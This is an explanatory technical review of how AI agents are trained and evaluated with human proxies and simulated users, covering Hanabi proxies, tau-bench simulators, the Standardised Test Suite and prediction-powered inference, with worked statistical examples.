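Recorded games are the obvious source of realistic behaviour for a simulated game partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and try to build five stacks of cards in order. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

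Hanabi is a hard test of working with people because players rely heavily on what a hint implies. Agents trained only with copies of themselves can average 24.61 out of 25 points, but they often use conventions that no human partner would understand.

The researchers had 147,621 games from an online Hanabi community whose players share a family of conventions. They built the proxies in two stages:

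1. A network learned to predict each player's next action from everything that player had seen so far.
2. The network then played against copies of itself and learned from the score, with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour it had learned in the first stage.

The imitators produced by the first stage alone were fragile. Teams of them scored zero in 71% of three-player games. An imitator that makes one odd move can end up in a situation its human examples never covered, where it is likely to make another.

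Reinforcement learning fixes this by letting the network practise in such situations, but on its own it could also teach the network to play unlike a person. The second stage therefore minimises a combined loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the imitator's. Suppose the imitator gives a hint 90% of the time in some situation and discards a card otherwise. A proxy that hints 50% of the time gets a penalty of 0.37, and one that hints 1% of the time gets 3.8. The proxy can therefore change its behavior a little, but the penalty is large if it stops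 doing something that people usually do.

After the second stage, three-player teams scored zero in only 0.3% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.1. The three-player proxies averaged about 21, compared with 22.9 for people. When the researchers removed the penalty, the agents played worse and coordinated poorly with both the proxies and the imitators.

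### Are the proxies human enough?

Dizdarević and colleagues paired the proxies with the imitators, and the pairs often did well, which suggests that the proxies had kept the human conventions. They also tested how well the proxies predicted people's moves in games kept out of training. The two-player proxies' most likely action matched the person's move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less than for the imitators. For three players, accuracy was about 44%. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target, because several moves can be reasonable at once in Hanabi, but the second stage did make the proxies slightly less like people.

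In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when one was available, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

All of these checks use recorded games or models trained on them. None has a proxy play with a real person, which the researchers call the ultimate validation and leave to future work. The recordings can't show how someone would respond to a partner with strange habits, because nearly everyone in them had learned the same conventions. The proxies take their partner's earlier moves into account within a game, but a person would also learn from one game to the next.

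### What 3,079 games can teach

The challenge tests how well an agent can learn to play with people from a small amount of data. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games, about 2% of their collection, and kept the proxies on a server so that nobody could train against them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
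|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Imitation, then regularised reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Practice with copies of itself | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions in its prompt | None specific to Hanabi | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Imitation only | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
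| Best response to an imitator | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| The proxies with each other | Full collection | 22.8 | 20.9 |

The best two-player entrant, *off-belief learning*, used no human games. It trains an agent to interpret moves by what they literally reveal rather than by private conventions, so a stranger can make sense of its play. The "best response" agents practise with an imitator, and they scored three points higher with two players and seven higher with three when the method used the full collection instead of the released games. These gains roughly measure the value of the missing human data, but the comparison favours the full collection because the proxies were built from the same games.

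The DeepSeek-R1 result comes from an early-2025 model and only 100 games, so it says little about current language models.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Recording 147,621 conversations with customers would be much harder than recording card games, so most teams have a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer gets instructions such as "return the air purifier". The agent has to find the order, follow the company's rules and make the right change to a database, which a program then checks.

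Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's instructions to 451 people. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, and the researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

To compare the simulators with people, they defined the *User-Sim Index*:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

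$D_1$ to $D_4$ cover four areas of behaviour, and each is an average over several simple measurements. For a measurement with the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 7.

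To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at each level, and averaged the gaps. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. One group of participants compared with the others scored 92.7.

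| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style ($D_1$) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give, and when ($D_2$) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty ($D_3$) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors ($D_4$) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |

The index gives equal weight to a customer's punctuation habits and to whether the agent succeeds, so two simulators with the same total can differ a lot in usefulness. It also compares averages across all conversations, so a simulator could score well without resembling any individual customer. The measure of reactions to errors counts words such as "useless" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

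### Customers who are too helpful

The simulated customers mostly made the agent's job easier. In one retail task, a participant who was asked for identification typed only a name and a postcode, tried a username after an error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. When an agent looked up the wrong flight booking, the participant repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

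The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users and at higher rates with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rates were lower with four small models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator can therefore make a task harder without making it more realistic.

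Simulators also rated the agent more generously than participants did. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points more human-like on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave it overall scores that were higher by 18% of the scale. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's own program didn't agree with people either. Participants thought that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Some of these are probably the program's mistakes, since a task can have more than one acceptable outcome and researchers have found faulty tasks in this version of the test. But a customer can't see the database, and may leave happy without knowing that the agent refunded the wrong item. Neither verdict is right in every case.

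The human data in the comparison has weaknesses too. Participants were playing a role and had no real money at stake. An AI judge also filtered their conversations for quality. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, people would look more uniform than they are.

To make a simulated user less helpful, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Descriptions of actual users may work better than general instructions. *SimulatorArena*, a collection of 909 annotated conversations between people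 and language models by Dou, Galley and colleagues, is cited by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that adding user profiles brings a simulator closer to human ratings.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

A simulator that matches the average customer may still match many real customers poorly. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent based on GPT-4o.

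| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries weren't significant.

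The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always did, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. Its success rate was almost exactly the same with speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten percentage points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulator would not see that the agent did worse with the second group.

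Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on many easier ones. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact, because they sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. On a new set of runs with the same simulator, the agent would do better on the "0%" tasks and worse on the "100%" tasks. This artefact can't explain the difference between the American groups, because they attempted the same tasks.

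The same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also changed with the simulator, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two teams tested their agents with different simulators, readers could easily mistake a difference that size for a better agent.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. In 62% of the human failures, the user had misunderstood something or left part of the task undone. An agent could prevent some of these by checking what the user meant, but a team that studies only simulated failures will see fewer of them and may not think to train the agent to check.

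### A simulator that learns to be difficult

If a language model trained to be a helpful assistant makes an unrealistic customer, a team can train one to be a customer instead. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, did this with models of four and nine billion parameters, in three stages:

1. The model read conversations between people and assistants and learned to predict what the person would write next. This stage used 21.2 million examples.
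2. It then trained on 2,155 conversations whose users had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The model learned to write a private thought before each message.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for realistic behaviour on 24 tasks. In one of them, it had to act out one of 13 habits found in real conversations, such as judging a reply by a standard it never mentioned, adding requirements late, or not answering a question.

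The reward for the 13 habits was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the habit appears, $p$ whether it comes at a sensible moment, $n$ whether it seems natural, and $c$ whether it fits the facts of the case. The system halved the reward if the simulated customer described the habit instead of showing it, for instance by announcing that it was impatient.

On τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when three frontier models played the user, compared with 63.6% with real users. The purpose-built simulators that Phan and colleagues tested, including several from other teams, all came within 10.3 points of the human rate. The larger MIMESIS model had a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Two groups of real people differ by about 0.081, so by this measure the MIMESIS model was as close to real people as the two groups are to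 each other.

This comparison may be flawed because the human and simulated customers may have talked to different agents. Phan and colleagues say that the agent was GPT-5.5, but their human success rate and human scores for each area of behaviour are identical to those of Zhou and colleagues, whose participants talked to GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused those results, part of the 20-point gap could come from a stronger agent rather than from easier customers. A perfectly realistic simulator would then give GPT-5.5 a success rate above 63.6%, and one that matched 63.6% would be too difficult.

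MIMESIS also didn't match people in every respect. It scored 51.8 for communication style, below GPT-5.5's 55.2, and its total on a five-part version of the index was about the same as that of an earlier simulator, Osim-8B. Two-thirds of its training conversations in the habits task featured one of the 13 habits. That share was a design choice and may not reflect how often real customers are difficult.

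Phan and colleagues then trained agents with the same reinforcement learning method, using either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user, and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine simulators.

Using the simulated users' private thoughts in training raised the average further, to 31.1. After each conversation, another model read what the simulated user had thought of a reply and wrote a short note on how to improve it. Training then reinforced most strongly the words in the reply that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the note. The finished agent works without notes or thoughts. No real person talked to any of these agents, so the experiment shows that the training carries over to other simulators but leaves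 open whether it carries over to people.

### From simulated users to real ones

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested their assistants on people. They trained copies of one small language model with different user simulators and kept everything else the same, including the AI judges that supplied the reward. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model after training on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

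The researchers randomly assigned each of 283 people a type of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and worked on the piece for at least five turns. Each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked one.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
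| Trained with WildChat simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with WildChat simulator, against role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The first row shows the risk of judging an agent with the simulator it trained on. Training raised the assistant's average score in conversations with the role-playing simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people either couldn't tell the difference or didn't care about it.

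Testing an assistant with a simulator it had not trained with gave a better indication of how it would perform with real users. When the WildChat simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 82.5 and the one trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the two scored almost the same. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest testing with other simulators as a cheap substitute for a user study, which gives some support to Phan and colleagues' results with nine simulators. However, this is a single study with small assistants, and a simulator can expose a weakness only if its behaviour triggers that weakness.

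Making the role-play more realistic helped somewhat. AI judges compared responses to real user requests and preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator to the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 60%, and adding personalities such as "impatient" raised it to 61%. Training the simulator on human data from WildChat raised the win rate to 68%, and using a larger model for that simulator raised it to 75%. A larger model brought no significant improvement when the simulator only role-played.

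The benefit was largest for creative writing, and there was no significant difference for maths or coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a second test with people. It used simulated users to train an agent that asks questions about an image someone wants to create, then tested the agent in 456 rounds with 76 participants. When people answered three to five questions, the trained agent's questions improved the match to a reference image more than the untrained agent's did. The trained agent asked more questions than the untrained one in simulation, but real participants answered it fewer times than the untrained one, though they had more text to read and write. At a median of seven minutes a round, the test took roughly 54 hours of participants' time, far less than training with people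 would have required.

### Does a simulator have to be realistic?

Work in robotics suggests that a simulation doesn't have to match reality exactly to be useful. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulation instead of perfecting it. One team trained a robotic hand in simulation while changing the size, weight and friction of the objects, and the skill carried over to a physical hand. The simulated objects didn't have to be exact copies of real ones because the real ones fell within the range of variation.

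The same approach could work for people. An agent that has coped with simulated users who ramble, forget their order number and change their minds may cope with real customers, even if none of the simulated users was quite like them. MIMESIS's 13 habits and the personalities in Suh and colleagues' study are steps in this direction.

Engineers know roughly how slippery a real object can be, but nobody has a similar list of parameters for human behaviour. Varying a simulated user's personality doesn't help if every version still gives its postcode without being asked. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, invented variety helped less than real conversations did, which suggests that it missed things people do. The same study provides the strongest evidence for realism, although it measured usefulness. Training the simulator on human data made people prefer the resulting assistant.

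However, not every kind of realism matters for training. MIMESIS had a less human style than GPT-5.5, but agents trained with it did better with other simulators. It is probably more important for a simulator to withhold information when people would than to use dashes as rarely as they do.

Measuring an agent is more demanding. For a company to claim from simulations that its agent resolves 80% of customers' problems, the simulated customers have to be about as difficult as the real ones. Ranking agents requires less, provided that the simulator raises all their scores equally. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of real users and agent B, which is better at drawing out missing information, with 65%. A simulator that adds 15 points to both still puts B first. But if the simulated users volunteer all the information, B's skill no longer helps, and A might score 80% and B 75%, which reverses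 the ranking.

A simulator can also become less realistic as the agent trains. It learns from people's responses to particular assistants, which in Suh and colleagues' version of WildChat were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024. As an agent improves, it will say things those assistants never said, and the simulator will have to extrapolate how a person would react. Reward models need on-policy data for the same reason. Suh and colleagues tested for part of the problem with a second simulator, trained on later conversations with other assistants, and the assistant trained on the older data still did best. For agents that change more than theirs did, they suggest retraining the simulator as the agent develops, which would require new conversations between the current agent and real people.

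## How can agents be evaluated without hundreds of hours of human time?

An agent trained with a reward model or a simulated user still has to work with real people, and the most direct test is to let people use it. This took the Playhouse team about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or 183 hours. The team later evaluated more than 500 agents with a method that required less human time. Testing them all in live sessions would have taken over 90,000 hours.

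*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares live evaluation with three alternatives: measuring how well an agent predicts recorded human actions, scoring it on scripted tasks, and having annotators judge recordings of its behaviour.

### People go easy on weak agents

Live evaluation comes closest to measuring what the team wanted to know, but it gives researchers little control. Participants choose their own requests, so no two agents face the same test. Scores also varied between participants, and between sessions with the same participant.

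Participants also gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which inflated those agents' scores. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent succeeds at 80% and 40%. If half of all requests are easy, the strong agent scores 75% and the weak one 60%. If participants instead make three-quarters of the weak agent's requests easy, it scores 70%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5.

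Live sessions also exclude agents that can't respond in real time. The team's largest agent performed best on recordings but was too slow for a live session.

### Tests that need no participants

*Prediction loss* takes the least human time to measure. Researchers compute the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives to each of a person's actions, which is the loss that imitation learning minimises, and average it over recordings the agent hasn't trained on. A computer can track it throughout training.

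The trouble is that every action counts equally, and most actions hardly matter. In the Playhouse, many of them consist of doing nothing. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds, or 450 actions, and only one of those actions is the grasp that picks up the cup:

| | Probability given to each routine action | Probability given to the grasp | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 1% | 0.0614 |
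| Agent B | 94% | 90% | 0.0620 |

Agent A has the lower loss, but it will almost never pick up the cup at the right moment. Similarly, in the team's earlier Playroom experiments, agents trained partly by reinforcement learning predicted human actions less well than agents trained only by imitation, but people judged them more successful.

A scripted task pairs a generated instruction, such as putting one object next to another, with a program that checks the result. Unlike prediction loss, it can show which skill an agent lacks. But each script takes work to write and maintain, and a program can't easily mark the answer to "what are you looking at right now". An agent can also do well on scripted tasks without being much use to anyone, as happened with the agents trained directly on scripted rewards. For example, an agent that moves objects perfectly but can't speak would get full marks on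 a lifting task.

### The Standardised Test Suite

To get human judgement without live sessions, the team built the *Standardised Test Suite*, or STS, from recordings of two people playing together. It covers 16 kinds of request, with ten scenarios for each, and includes easy and hard ones. None of the 160 scenarios came from the training data. An evaluation works like this:

1. The system rebuilds the house as it was at the start of the recording.
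2. It replays the episode up to a chosen moment, usually around the time of the instruction. The agent receives the original solver's observations, and the system makes it take the solver's actions.
3. The agent takes control and acts freely for a fixed time, while the system records what it does.
4. The system repeats this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 recordings, called *continuations*.
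5. Annotators watch each continuation and mark the first moment of success or failure.
6. The agent's score is the share of continuations in which it succeeds.

In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to touch a particular candle with a pillow. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the right candle. Another picked up a yellow candle, which the instruction mentioned only as a landmark, and touched it to a cushion. The second agent could evidently handle objects but misunderstood the instruction. Knowing that is more useful to a developer than seeing a lower average score.

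Evaluating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation. If live evaluation took the 183 hours of play, this method took at most about 30 hours, or 69 seconds per continuation. Live participants gave about 3.5 instructions per episode, which works out to one verdict every 86 seconds. Most of the saving therefore comes from needing fewer verdicts (1,600 instead of about 7,700), not from judging each one faster. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with a quarter fewer annotators.

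Fixed scenarios make comparisons between agents more precise, but some uncertainty remains. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Its score is then accurate to within about 1.7 points for these 160 scenarios, but only to within about 5 points for new scenarios of the same kind. Running more continuations of the same scenarios would hardly reduce the 5-point margin.

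Annotators reached close to 90% *balanced accuracy* on reference episodes with known answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes they judge correctly and the share of failures they judge correctly. If both are 90%, an agent with a true success rate $p$ will get an average score of

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

Agents that truly succeed 60% and 80% of the time will score 58% and 74%. Annotators' errors shrink the gap by a fifth but leave the order unchanged, as long as annotators are equally accurate with both.

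Human players averaged only about 73% on the suite, although experts got close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures. In 25 of them the player hadn't tried at all, and another 34 involved clumsiness, running out of time or trouble with the controls. In the remaining 41, the annotator had made a mistake, applied the instruction very strictly or faced an ambiguous answer. Lack of effort and overly strict marking therefore lower the average human score, so an agent can match it without doing as well as a person who tries.

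### Which cheap test agrees with live judgement?

The team ranked its agents by each method and compared the rankings. A *rank correlation* of 1 means two methods rank the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Human time for each new agent | What researchers control | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | None | The recordings | 0.46 |
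| Scripted tasks | None, once someone has written the scripts | The instruction and the definition of success | 0.64 |
| Annotated recordings (STS) | About 30 hours | The scenario and the moment of takeover | 0.81 |
| Live evaluation | About 183 hours | The general prompt | – |

The order makes sense, but the differences are less certain than they look. The significance levels for the first two correlations fit a sample of about 19 agents. With that many, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.93 where the measured value is 0.81, and from about 0.26 to 0.85 where it is 0.64. The agents also differed enormously, and included one that couldn't see and one trained on a sixteenth of the data, which any sensible test would rank below the rest. Developers more often have to choose between two good agents, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't show that the STS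 can tell them apart.

Prediction loss and scripted tasks are still useful early on, because they quickly identify very bad agents. Both became less informative as the agents improved. Many of the better agents had almost the same prediction loss.

### A partner who stands still

Once the agent takes over, the setter stops moving and typing, because nobody is there to play the role and the recorded actions that follow might no longer fit. The STS therefore can't test whether an agent uses the answer to a clarifying question well, or whether it can hand an object to someone who reaches for it.

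The team suggests splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing one reply. But the agent then always starts from a situation that a competent person created, and never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes. Another agent could play the setter, though this has all the problems of simulated users.

The suite also needs an environment that can return to an exact earlier state. That took a lot of engineering work even in a simulator, and it is probably impossible in a real kitchen.

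Scenarios also become less useful as agents improve, because once agents pass all the easy ones, scores may stall even if the agents are still getting better. The team's later suite, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew its scenarios from sessions in which people were told to challenge the agent. Because the team used STS scores to decide which agents to develop, it had to keep checking that those scores still agreed with live judgement.

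### Correcting a model's verdicts with a few human ones

Thirty hours per agent is still a lot, so an obvious next step is to train a model to replace the annotators. The Playhouse team had tried this in the Playroom. A model trained on annotated human play reached 82% balanced accuracy on new human episodes but only 62% on the best agent's episodes. Guessing would get 50%, and people reached about 90%.

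A model like that can help evaluators learn more from the same number of human judgements, but it can't replace annotators. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Suppose people have rated 500 sessions with an agent as satisfactory (1) or not (0), and another 10,000 sessions are unrated. A model predicts the rating for all 10,500 sessions.

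1. Average the predictions for the 10,000 unrated sessions. The result is 0.70.
2. On the 500 rated sessions, compare the predictions with the ratings. The predictions are 0.06 too high on average.
3. Subtract the average error from the average prediction: 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

In symbols, with $f$ for a prediction, $Y$ for a rating, $n$ rated sessions and $N$ unrated ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

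where $\tilde X_j$ is an unrated session and $X_i$ is a rated one. If the rated sessions are a random sample, the model's average error on them is, on average, the same as its error on the rest. The error cancels, and the estimate is correct on average however biased the model is.

The two averages come from separate sessions, so their variances add. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items, which gives the standard error:

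$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}} \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sqrt n}$$

for the ratings alone. Here $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, $\sigma_f$ that of the predictions and $\sigma_{f-Y}$ that of the errors. $N$ is large, so the second term under the root is tiny. What matters is whether the model's errors vary less than the ratings do.

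In the example, $\sigma_Y$ is 0.48. Suppose $\sigma_f$ is 0.35 and the correlation between the predictions and the ratings is 0.7. Then $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is 0.34 and the standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.021 for the ratings alone. Reaching the same precision without a model would take 930 ratings.

### When predictions save nothing

The variance of the errors depends on the correlation, $\rho$:

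$$\sigma_{f-Y}^2 = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_Y$$

If $\rho$ is below $\sigma_f / (2\sigma_Y)$, which is 0.36 in the example, the model's errors vary more than the ratings do, and the estimate is worse with the model than without it.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the predictions a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

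The bars stand for averages. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the ratings. The variance is a quadratic function of $\lambda$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight and the variance that results:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f\,(1 + n/N)}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

| Correlation between predictions and ratings | What 500 ratings are worth, original method | What they are worth with the best weight |
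|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,034 | 2,188 |
| 0.7 | 930 | 938 |
| 0.5 | 603 | 656 |
| 0.2 | 395 | 520 |
| 0 | 321 | 500 |

With many unrated sessions, the share of ratings saved is roughly $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's predictions and human ratings, so a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of them. Always predicting 0.3 too high doesn't reduce the savings, because the correction removes a constant error, but a model that is right on average saves nothing if it can't tell good sessions from bad ones. If half of all episodes succeed, a verdict model that is 62% accurate on both successes and failures has a correlation of 0.24 with the truth and would save about 6% of the annotations. Even a model that matched people's 90% accuracy would save only 64%.

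The best weight also has to be estimated from the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few ratings, estimating it can add more error than the predictions remove. If the correlation between predictions and ratings is zero, the weighted method always does slightly worse than ignoring the model.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full, so the right answer was known. Intervals based on an automatic metric alone were narrow but very misleading. With one language-model judge, they contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Adding human scores for a small sample raised this to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those based on human scores alone.

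Gao and colleagues also found that comparisons were more precise when both systems translated the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, even with the predictions. The STS gives every agent the same scenarios by design, but live evaluation doesn't. In simulations with small samples, the standard test could produce too many false positives. As a safer option, they offer a *permutation test*, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences to work out how large a difference could arise by chance.

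All of this assumes that the model wasn't trained on the ratings used to correct it. A model usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, so the correction comes out too small and the interval too narrow. Training on half the ratings and using the other half for the correction avoids this, but wastes scarce data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead trains several models, each on all but one part of the ratings, and checks each model on the part left out of its training. Its intervals were narrower than those from splitting the data in half and still came close to the intended coverage.

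### Fifteen thousand users of a coding agent

Prediction-powered inference suits agents that are already in use, because they produce thousands of sessions but few ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) applied their version, PULSE, to OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and fixes software. Each time the agent stopped work, a prompt in the chat window let the user rate it from one to five stars. More than 15,000 people took part in over 36,000 sessions and rated 1,747 of those sessions, about 5%.

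To predict the missing ratings, the researchers described each session by 15 features, including the user's mood, the number of messages, signs that the agent had misunderstood the request, and whether anyone had saved the code to the shared project. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with real ratings, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for language models that read the whole session. The language models also gave lower ratings than the users did, whereas simulated customers had rated their agents too highly.

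Chen and colleagues then randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. They tested changes to the underlying language model, to whether the agent shows the user a plan, and to how soon it summarises a long conversation to save memory. To compare the methods fairly, they used 150 ratings per version. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction, ratings only | Effect with predictions added |
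|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing a plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing when the agent summarises | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The intervals were 39.5% narrower on average with the predictions, and two more of the differences became statistically significant.

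### Did the intervals really shrink by 40%?

That improvement is much larger than a correlation of 0.29 should produce. With 20 unrated sessions for every rated one, the formula gives an 8% reduction in variance, which narrows the interval by about 4%. The reported narrowing for the random forest was 5.5% to 65%. Narrowing an interval by 61.5%, as in the comparison of the two Claude models, would require a correlation of about 0.95 between the predictions and the ratings.

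A simpler model, logistic regression, narrowed the intervals by 3% to 6%. This was in line with the formula, which gives about 3% for the model's correlation of 0.24.

One possible explanation is that the random forest was trained on the same ratings it was used to help analyse. Random forests can come close to memorising their training data, which would make their errors on those sessions look tiny. Chen and colleagues measured the 0.29 on sessions held out of training, but they don't report whether they also held out the sessions in these four comparisons. They attribute the variation to the model fitting the sessions in some comparisons better than others.

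Until someone settles this, logistic regression's 3% to 6% is the safer estimate of what the method saved here. With savings that small, the comparison between the two Claude models would probably remain inconclusive, and the benefit of showing a plan would be borderline. The ratings alone showed lower satisfaction with GPT-5, so that finding doesn't depend on the predictions.

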